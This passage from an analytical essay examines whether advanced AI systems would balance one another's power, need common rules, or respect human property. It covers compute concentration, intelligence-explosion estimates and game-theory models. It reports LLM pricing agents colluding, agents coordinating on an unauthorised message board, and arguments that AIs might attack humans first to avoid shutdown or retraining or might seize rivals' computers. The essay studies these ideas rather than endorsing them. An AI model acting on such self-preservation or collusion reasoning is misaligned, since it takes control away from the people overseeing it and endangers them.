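Bullock and colleagues recommend measures that limit the state while allowing it to use AI. Encryption and other privacy tools would make surveillance harder, and human officials would supervise automated decisions. Governments could also use AI to consult millions of citizens about a policy. The paper does not test whether these measures would preserve the balance.

### AI as a participant in the contest

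Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems are already social actors alongside people, the state and businesses, not just tools that governments and citizens use. They do not claim that these systems are conscious. In their view, a system is an actor if others must adapt to it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They compare this to the way the law treats a company as a person.

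Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI's power is most obvious in its control over what information people see and how they interpret it, but they expect it could also gain economic, legal and physical power. They propose dividing power as the US constitution does. For example, local communities could refuse to allow an AI system, while a central body could investigate how organisations use AI. The law could also forbid AI from deciding certain matters, such as criminal sentences. They liken their goal, a society that is both stable and full of opportunity, to the narrow corridor.

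The examples Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give raise a doubt about whether AI systems are actors. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, and abandoned it after a public outcry. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's". Students and applicants could not override these systems, but the organisations using them could, so the power seems to have belonged to the organisations. They partly accept this when they say that AI borrows its authority from the people and institutions that rely on it. A system that could keep its position against the wishes of those people and institutions would be a much clearer case of an actor.

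Even if some AI systems are actors, the corridor might disappear when they arrive. Acemoglu and Robinson proved their result for two contestants, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues offer no equivalent proof for four. They leave case studies and simulations to later research, and also whether different AI systems would use power in similar ways or become distinct kinds of actor with different incentives.

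## How equal in power would advanced AI systems be?

Genoa's clans kept the peace while they were roughly equal in strength, and a similar test could apply to AI systems if they came to hold power of their own. But "an AI system" can mean several things. A model is a large file of numbers that a developer has trained, and any number of copies of it can run at once. The test could therefore compare single models, all the running copies of each model, the companies that own the models, or the states that can command those companies.

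Even if AI models are equally capable, the companies and governments that control them can be very unequal in power. Suppose two companies own equally good models, but one has enough chips to run a million copies and the other can run only 100,000. The first company has ten times the workforce. If both companies are in the same country, its government might be able to command all 1.1 million copies, while a neighbouring government commands none.

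Price can have the same effect as a shortage of chips. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55, but Sol cost about an eighth as much per task. With the same budget, Sol could attempt about eight times as many tasks. Computing power can also make a single copy more capable. Opus 5.5 scored only 35 on its lowest effort setting, and reaching 58 cost ten times as much.

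Companies don't always control the chips that run their models. The research group Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on large cloud companies for computing power. Those cloud companies also sell access to the two developers' models, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a developer may be unable to switch the chips used for those sales to its own research. Google owns its chips, but Epoch AI notes that it divides them among its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers.

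### The gap between leading models

By mid-November 2026, three companies had models within five points of one another on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
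| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |

The ranking of models also depends on the task. In October, six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found a similar split on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but lost to it in software engineering by 164 to 167.

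These scores are at best a rough guide to power. A point on the index has no fixed meaning outside the tests, so scoring 65 rather than 62 doesn't mean a model is 5 percent stronger. The rankings also leave out models that laboratories use only internally.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them four months behind the best closed models in May 2026. Epoch AI compares this gap, eight points on its index, to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In August, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated that lag at six to seven months.

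Open models may lag further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, found that they were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind when the questions were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October so that most of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The company also changed several of the tests, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase.

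### Chips and the companies that make them

Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than one would expect from the model scores. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, most of it on chips Google designed itself.

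The laboratories use less computing power than these figures might imply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied laboratories together probably used less than half. Epoch AI separately judged that OpenAI had much more computing power than Anthropic and may have had slightly more than Google DeepMind. Less than a year later, Anthropic had the top-scoring model. A laboratory with fewer chips can evidently still build the best model, although it may be able to run fewer copies of it.

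Markets are more concentrated further up the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share of a market. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopolist scores 10,000. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The last column below gives the number of equal firms that would produce each score.

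| Step in the supply chain | Concentration score | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

The first row probably understates the leaders' position, because it counts usage. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of the market for leading models. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may also rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier. A customer who can choose among five models could therefore still depend on one firm.

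Akimitsu argues that the danger at the top of the supply chain is losing an input altogether. A higher price for gallium, a metal used in some chips, would barely change the cost of the finished product, but an export ban could stop production. The ban's effect would be slow, since chips already in data centres would keep working. Control of these inputs is therefore a better guide to who can grow over the next few years than to who would win a fight tomorrow.

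States matter most at this level. The five big owners of computing power are all American, which gives the US government a great deal of potential control. But the machines that print advanced chips come from a Dutch company, most advanced packaging is done in Taiwan, and China produces almost all the world's gallium. Each government can withhold something the others need, much as Parliament could withhold a king's taxes. Akimitsu finds that this concentration comes from where firms built factories and refineries and has little to do with geology, so governments can reduce their dependence by paying for new plants.

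### Why a small lead can matter

Whether a gap of a few points or a few months is trivial or decisive could depend on the kind of contest. In the contest function used earlier for the two armed leaders, the exponent m measures how much an advantage in strength counts. If one side is 20 percent stronger, it wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 86 percent when m is 10.

Nobody has measured m for a conflict between AI systems. One reason to expect a high value in cyber conflict is that an attack that works once can often work against many similar machines within minutes. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in every completed run of its hardest cyber test, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never passed. GPT-6 Astra is only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch AI's index, half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But nobody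 was defending the test network, so the result shows only how sharply success can rise against a fixed obstacle. The same four-point advantage might help much less against an opponent with a similar model.

The number of rivals matters as much as the size of the lead. Suppose one system has a strength of 1.2 and two others have a strength of 1 each, with m at 10. The leader would beat either rival alone 86 percent of the time. If the two joined forces and their strengths added up, its chance would fall to less than 1 percent. A decisive technology therefore gives the leader a large advantage over each rival alone but leaves it very vulnerable if they unite. By this measure, three companies within five points of one another look closer to elite parity than a ranking suggests, provided the second and third would unite against the first rather than collude with it.

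### When AI does the research

The leading systems may not stay this close. AI companies increasingly use their own models to improve the next ones, so the company with the best model may also improve fastest.

The argument is about *software efficiency*, which is how much an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Researchers write r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by about 2.3. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which keeps r down.

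Now suppose AI does all the research, and that making the software twice as efficient lets a laboratory do twice as much research a year with the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the laboratory works twice as fast. The time each doubling takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. If r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer. The accelerating case, with r above 1, is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

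This changes how much a rival's delay benefits the leader. The table shows how much more efficient the leader's software is than the rival's at each date, assuming that the leader's efficiency doubles in the first six months and that the rival follows the same path three months later.

| r | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months | Lead after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 38% | 29% | 23% |
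| 1.2 | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 46% | 83% | 387% |

The rival stays three months behind. With r at 0.7 its disadvantage shrinks, but with r at 2 the leader's software is almost five times as efficient as the rival's within a year and a half. Powell identified large, rapid shifts in power like this as a cause of war.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed measurements of past software progress and concluded that r could well be above 1. One of the better estimates is about 1.4, for image-recognition software. In a later paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden adjusted the evidence and reached a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If equal proportional steps within that range are equally likely, there is about a 58 percent chance that r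 exceeds 1. Davidson and Houlden thought it somewhat more likely than not that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and they put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20 percent.

The main objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs to finish, a researcher who thinks instantly will only halve the total time. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from AI companies to estimate how easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They could do so easily in one version of the model, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Davidson has replied that AI researchers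 could learn more from small experiments and design each one better. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, but if the second version is right, whoever has the most chips for research will have the advantage, and a lead in software alone will matter less.

The laboratories have not yet fully automated research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August AI agents at Anthropic found better ways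 to reduce several kinds of misbehaviour in small models than 28 experienced researchers had proposed.

Choosing what to work on seems harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for people. As long as people have to supply that judgement, their working speed limits the whole cycle. The rapid rise in OpenAI's figures suggests that this limit could loosen soon.

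### What helps followers catch up

The falling price of any given level of ability is one of several things that have kept the leaders from pulling away so far. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year. But cheaper computing also lets the leaders run more copies, so falling prices help followers mainly with tasks where a certain level of ability is enough.

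Followers can also copy a better model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation and gives them some of its ability without repeating the research. Open weights make copying easier, since anyone can download the finished model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses download records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, to show how quickly a lead can pass to others. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, China's share of downloads was 17 percent and the United States' was 16 percent, and most of the rest went to models from individuals and international groups.

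Downloading a model is much easier than running it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model on the Intelligence Index, on 5 November 2026. Wen Zhou (问舟, 2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IThome, calculates that the files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far too much for a home computer to run. Although anyone may download a copy, those who can run it at full strength are mostly companies, universities and governments.

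Staff also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, much as the Bangladeshi workers trained by Daewoo later took their skills to other clothing firms. A researcher who changes jobs can tell a new employer which ideas failed, and that may save months of experiments.

These forces could offset the feedback from automated research. In the last row of the table, where r is 2, if a rival had cut its delay from three months to one by the eighteenth month, the leader's software would be about twice as efficient as the rival's, instead of almost five times. But the same automation could weaken the forces that help followers. Automated researchers do not leave for a competitor, as human researchers can. A company could also keep its best model to itself if it earned more by using the model for research than by selling it, and rivals could then neither learn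 from the model's answers nor download its weights.

Copying the leader's model also does little for a follower that is short of chips. Each of the follower's copies would be as capable as one of the leader's, but a leader with ten times the computing power could run ten times as many.

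## Would many AI systems act as separate parties that need common rules?

A million copies of one model can do a great deal of work, but they may count as only one member of a coalition. Rents kept the two armed leaders at peace because each had his own income to lose and because they could not merge into one person. Elites have tried to approximate a merger by marrying into each other's families, with limited success. AI systems of equal strength might have nothing to divide because they share the same goals, or they might merge in ways that people cannot. In either case, they would have little use for common rules.

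### When do many copies count as one party?

Identical parameters don't settle whether two copies of a model are on the same side. Suppose ten thousand copies all want a certain hospital to exist, and none cares which of them holds the money for it. Nobody could then win one copy's loyalty by offering it a privilege. If each copy instead wanted to control as much money as it could, the copies would be just as similar, but they would have as much to quarrel over as the Genoese clans did.

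Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they define a single AI by its aims. They count any amount of machinery as one AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows", however many copies it includes. They think the choice of definition is probably a matter of words. But their definition makes it hard to count the parties in advance, since copies that cooperate over small things might still compete over large ones.

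Copies of one model can also come to differ. A company may train some of them further for a particular job, which could change their aims. Copies also work for different people. If one negotiates for a landlord and another for the tenant, and each only follows its instructions, the parties are the landlord and the tenant, who are already subject to laws. If training has given both copies the same strong aim of their own, they may act as one party, separate from both the landlord and the tenant.

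### Merging and mutual inspection

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even AIs with different aims might not need law the way people do. One AI could inspect another's mind to check whether it was honest. If minds were too hard to read, AIs could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. Two AIs could also merge, or jointly build a successor to pursue a combination of their goals.

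A successor of this kind could solve the problem of the leader who found silver and would have broken a treaty once his new army arrived. If both leaders could hand their soldiers to an agent that was certain to give each of them his agreed share, neither could break the treaty later. The handover would still be dangerous, because whoever gave up his soldiers first would be defenseless against the other, but handing them over in small steps would reduce the danger.

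In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi doubts that AIs could fully trust such an arrangement. According to bargaining theory, private information and the inability to bind one's future self are obstacles even for fully rational parties. For example, an AI that knew a secret route into a rival's computers could prove its strength by revealing the route, but the rival would then block it. Exchanging parameters would not remove these obstacles, because neural networks are "opaque even to themselves". One side could also hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to check the design.

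AIs would not need to be certain of each other's honesty to merge. Suppose an AI can secure 66 a year by threatening war, while a merger would give it 70 if the other side is honest and nothing if the other side has cheated. It gains by merging if it is more than about 94 percent sure that the other side is honest. If war were so destructive that the threat could secure only 32, it would need to be only about 46 percent sure. An AI that would lose more in a war therefore needs less inspection before it merges.

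Assadi accepts that AIs will probably coordinate better than people do, so the dispute is about how much better. AIs that remained separate and somewhat unsure of each other would still find rules useful. If they could see each other's aims clearly and hold each other to a combined plan, the bargain that North and colleagues describe would be at most a brief stage before they merged.

### Would agents without human limits value rules?

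The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao of the University of Toronto gives a different reason why AI might make law less important. In a 2024 lecture at Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, he argued that the value of governing people by law depends on human limits. People can remember and process only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and struggle to coordinate spontaneously in large numbers. General rules help them work around these limits. Advanced AI systems are less limited in these ways, so they have less reason to value rules, and AI may also let people overcome their own limits without rules. Chiao's chapter of the same title appeared in *Artificial Intelligence, Humans and the Law* (Routledge, October 2025).

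The argument is strong in the case of speed limits. A speed limit is a crude rule that suits drivers who cannot calculate the best speed for each stretch of road, and cars that constantly exchanged information could do without it. But if two cars are heading for the same gap in the traffic, better information alone won't determine which should have it.

The impersonal rules in North and colleagues' theory deal mainly with conflicts between parties with different aims. English landowners wanted equal treatment in court partly because a king might otherwise take their land, and he could have done so even if every judge had a perfect memory. In Weingast's model, two groups also use a rule to identify which acts they should resist together. AIs might agree on this faster than the Whigs and Tories did, but they would still need to agree. Chiao's argument is therefore a good reason for AIs with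 shared aims to do without law, but a weaker one for rivals.

### Trading under inherited law

AI agents might instead remain separate and keep trading under laws derived from today's. One reason is that they are unlikely to become perfect at coordination all at once. Developers already merge models by combining their parameters, but this differs from two agents agreeing to pursue both their aims in fixed proportions. If the ability to make such agreements grows slowly, people will have time to notice and respond.

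Wealth, company revenue and national power also tend to be unequally distributed, but usually no single person, company or country holds more than about 80 percent of the total. An agent that faced several rivals of comparable strength could lose a war, and would waste resources even if it won. Trade would let it pursue almost any aim, including a strange one, at less risk. The agents could rely on existing law instead of having to agree on new rules.

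This reasoning resembles that of the two armed leaders and has the same weak points. If victory is permanent, the gain can be so large that the losses from war hardly matter. An AI with a temporary advantage might also attack before people learned to control it better. Companies and countries may also be the wrong comparison, since among large animals a single species, humans, holds most of the power.

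The argument also depends on who controls force within the legal system. A law that lets AIs own property but leaves them out of government could break down if they came to own nearly everything, because governments would be tempted to take that property back and the AIs would have reason to arm themselves.

### Collusion among pricing agents

Researchers have had today's AI agents set prices to test whether they can sustain bargains. Two sellers earn more if both keep prices high, but either can win customers by undercutting the other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which agents built on large language models charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Small changes in the instructions greatly affected how far prices rose above that level. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic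 Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that collusion was steadier when the experimenters optimised the instructions for profit, and that it carried over to new markets.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how similar the sellers were. Their agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. A "patient" agent had to consider profits over a long period, and an "impatient" one only immediate profit.

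| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler trial-and-error algorithm | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two agents running the same model acted for separate sellers, but they colluded more than most of the dissimilar pairs. A difference in model size barely reduced collusion, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Differences in patience or information reduced it more. The fall in collusion from three sellers to five fits North and colleagues' view that a coalition can grow too large to be stable. However, a seller in this market cannot destroy its rival, so the result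 for models of unequal size is weak evidence about whether armed parties need to be equally strong.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a market where both buyers and sellers make offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, but they often earned less in the sessions where they colluded more. Outside such experiments, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that AI agents had coordinated on a message board that nobody had authorised.

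### Does anyone punish a cheat?

High prices can come from habit or from a bargain. To tell the two apart, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price. They then compared its rival's response with what the rival did in the original market. If the rival's response made the cut unprofitable, the high price was self-enforcing.

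Of nine language models that received instructions but no special training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars and retaliation but never retaliated, so a rival relying on their stated plans would have predicted their behavior poorly.

Tran and Yu also trained small models by rewarding them for profit. A model trained against copies of itself settled on a fixed markup near the competitive level and ignored its rival. A model trained against a seller that copied its last price kept its own price high but did not respond to price cuts. A model trained against a seller that often undercut it began to match the cuts. When the researchers paired each of the last two models with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned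 about one and a half times the competitive profit. But only the models trained against the undercutting seller could punish each other for price cuts, and the punishment made a 10 percent cut unprofitable in just four of nine training runs.

A peaceful group of AI agents might be keeping a bargain or just repeating a habit, and their behaviour would look the same until one of them broke the peace. Copies of a model could also learn to keep a bargain with each other even if nobody had trained them to.

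The experiment is a simple form of the mutual inspection that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. An AI with a copy of its rival could put the copy in a simulated dispute and watch what it did, which people cannot do to one another. But such tests can mislead. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, most of the models that learned to wage them did so only in situations like those they had practised in. Mentioning a reference price in the instructions also made twelve of nineteen trained models hold that price instead of the one they had learned.

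### Agents under common rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked more directly whether AI agents gain from rules. Six language models played four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each player is tempted not to. In the simplest, each of two players in effect starts with 1 point and can give it up so that the other receives 2. If both give, both end with 2. But whatever the other does, a player ends with 1 more point by keeping theirs than by giving it up, so two selfish players end with 1 each.

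A binding contract can remove the temptation. Suppose a player who keeps a point while the other gives one must pay the giver 2. The keeper then ends with 1 instead of 3 and the giver with 2 instead of 0, so giving is better whatever the other player does.

Repeating the game can also make giving worthwhile without a contract. If there is always an 80 percent chance of another round, the players can expect five rounds. Two players who always give can expect 10 points each. If one player keeps the point from the start and the other then stops giving, the first player gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7.

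The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | All six models | After users switched |
|---|---|---|
| A single game with no extra rules | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's behaviour | 32% | not tested |
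| The same, with a record of earlier partners too | 23% | not tested |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| A contract with payments | 80% | 100% |

The models cooperated much less with strangers than with a familiar partner, even when they could see the stranger's record. North and colleagues expect impersonal rules to be most useful in this situation. The models also wrote the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. But the experimenters guaranteed that every contract would hold, whereas a dominant coalition has no court above it to enforce its agreements. AIs more powerful than any human court would have to build their own enforcer or rely on repeated dealings.

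### How far present agents can stand in for future ones

None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026. Tran and Yu trained models with at most four billion parameters, small enough for a laptop. These models failed to discover price wars, but that may not last. Simple algorithms that tried every possible price discovered them, but needed about thirty times as much experience.

Some evidence suggests that newer models fit the theory's assumptions better. In Tewolde and colleagues' single games, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most cases, while the newer models almost always acted in their own interest. Most of the newer models also did much better than GPT-4o once contracts or mediators were available. The one model that punished price cuts was among the more capable ones Tran and Yu tested, but it also kept notes in memory files, and they could not tell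 whether its capability or the notes made the difference.

A larger gap is that the pricing experiments and *CoopEval* assumed the agents were separate parties, since they gave each agent its own score or profit to maximise. The results therefore show how AIs might bargain if they had rival aims, but not whether advanced AIs would have them. A more informative experiment would have copies of one model work for two competing owners, then offer the copies something that served an aim from their shared training at both owners' expense. If the copies took it together, we could not count the parties by counting their owners.

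## Would AI systems have reason to respect human property?

AIs might keep strict rules among themselves and still take everything people own. Suppose AIs act on their own behalf, do almost all the work and keep what they earn, while people live on rent, interest and dividends from property they already have. The AIs could seize this property if enough of them joined in. Several writers argue that the AIs would have reason to leave it alone even if they did not care about people. In these arguments, an AI "wants" something if it reliably acts to bring it about, whether or not it feels anything.

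### Choosing a country to retire in

In *Prefer Law To Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compared living among very capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so it matters little whether their neighbours value their work. They need neighbours who will not rob them, and those neighbours can hold very different values. Hanson thought it mattered more that future machines use the same law with people as among themselves than that they have the right values. Most of the two dozen experts at a workshop he had just attended thought the right values were very important. If machines and people shared the same law, people could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world, however strange its other inhabitants were.

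This leaves open why much stronger neighbours would obey the law. Hanson gave his answer a day later in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. Working people could agree to take everything from retirees, but they don't. The theft would be hard to organise, so it would be worthwhile only if the victims were rich enough. A second theft would then be easier to organise, and any of the thieves might be the next victim. Victims with many friends and business partners would also hear about the plan early, and could suggest robbing somebody else instead.

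Hanson concluded that people would be safer if machines became part of ordinary society. In a 1994 essay, he had similarly advised letting computer copies of human minds work and trade through the same institutions as everyone else, and not treating them as property.

Workers have personal reasons to respect retirees' property, since most expect to grow old themselves and many have elderly parents. AI systems would not have the same stake in human property, because they don't expect to become human.

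### Why an AI might expect to be next

In a fuller version of the argument, Guive Assadi treats secure property as a *focal point*, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock, although neither cares about clocks. In the same way, people can respect existing ownership without liking or trusting one another, because they can predict from it what everyone else will defend.

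Assadi uses the example of Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win a war against Alaska. He thinks they hold back mainly because seizing that wealth would make everyone else wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, so those who took the wealth would also find less to buy with it.

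Guive Assadi's main historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921. The Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation and took crops from the peasants. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war was also ruining the country, so the seizures cannot explain all of the decline, but Lenin himself soon retreated from the policy.

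The reasoning carries over to AIs if there are many of them with different abilities. Suppose older models do simple work and newer ones do harder work. If AIs rob people because people are no longer useful, the older models can expect to be robbed too once better models replace them. The newest models may not expect anyone to rob them, but they still buy work from the older ones, which might refuse to work or demand higher pay. Filan objected that the newest models could seize the older ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replied that the older models could destroy the computers first.

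He therefore wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages and own property, which would give them something to lose in a revolt. He also thinks this would give companies a stronger reason to train AIs to share human aims, since an AI that could keep its wages would repay the cost of its training only if it wanted to. Filan pointed out that companies able to train such AIs would have little need for property rights to keep people safe. Assadi answered that the first AIs will probably be easy to train this way, but the aims of later generations may drift.

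### Three other rules AIs could settle on

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can profitably replace existing property rights with a different rule, such as one AI owning everything. An AI that could defeat everyone else and needed no trading partners would not have to care how others reacted. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 5 to 10 percent, partly because the supply of chips could not grow fast enough to support one.

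AIs that coordinate far better than people might also recognise property only among themselves. If they could trust one another completely, for example by merging, they would no longer need a general respect for property to keep the peace. Assadi doubts that they would reach that level of trust, and argues that more sophisticated parties do not usually rob less sophisticated ones. A man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon does not take his stock. However, the comparison is less convincing because police and courts protect the ice cream seller.

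Finally, AIs might protect the property of all AIs and nobody else. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world into two camps never lead to war, and that rival coalitions could each contain both AIs and people. He thinks a war between AIs and people is more likely if people deny AIs all rights, since this would give AIs a shared grievance. He compares this to slave revolts, some of which ended in indiscriminate killing. In 1804, after the Haitian Revolution, Haiti's ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French.

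Stronger societies have often robbed weaker ones, but Assadi says they rarely took everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles after the conquest of Mexico, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The clearest exception he knows of is Tasmania, where British settlers killed much of the population in the early nineteenth century and the authorities sent the survivors to a penal settlement. The gap in technology there was enormous, and the two peoples had never shared a legal system.

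These examples are less reassuring than they look. Assadi says that Spain kept the Aztec royals as nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern, and people who only collect dividends might not be useful to AIs in this way. He also concedes that taking part of a weaker group's property can be rational. He estimates the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

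### When trade is worth more than war

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, give a different reason for AIs to keep the peace. They consider AIs that are roughly as capable as people, so that either side might win a war. Under present law, an AI is the property of its developer, who has good reason to shut it down or retrain it if it pursues goals of its own. The AI therefore has a reason to disable people first. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game between two players, humans and AIs:

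| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking leaves each side better off, whatever the other side does. It brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and end up with 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. Threatening AIs with punishment does not help, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

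A ban on deleting or retraining AIs might help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people still make AIs work for them, but the ban leaves the AIs with a payoff of 1,500 and people with 3,500. AIs then do better to obey than to fight, and people do better to use them than to leave them alone. But this solution is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, AIs would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. People would also be tempted to weaken a ban that only costs them money.

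A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since the loser could not sue afterwards. Trade works better because both sides gain from it, and courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each deal is worth 3 units to each side, after 1,667 deals each has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. AIs would also need the right to own what they earn and to sue anyone who damages it.

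Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that war remains possible in this new game, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. They therefore suggest granting the rights while AIs are still weak, as a sign that people intend to keep trading.

The result also depends on how much each side cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out and say that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but more deals are enough only if they come quickly. If both sides value money due next year at 90 percent of money today, trade is worth more than 5,000 only if it brings in more than 500 a year, which takes at least 167 deals a year. At 100 deals a year, trade would never be worth more than 3,000, however long it lasted.

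The 5,000 for a successful attack is paid only once, which also favours peace. An AI that could run the economy alone would keep earning after winning, like the armed leader whose victory was permanent. Trade can restrain such an AI only if the AI earns more by trading with people than by running the economy without them.

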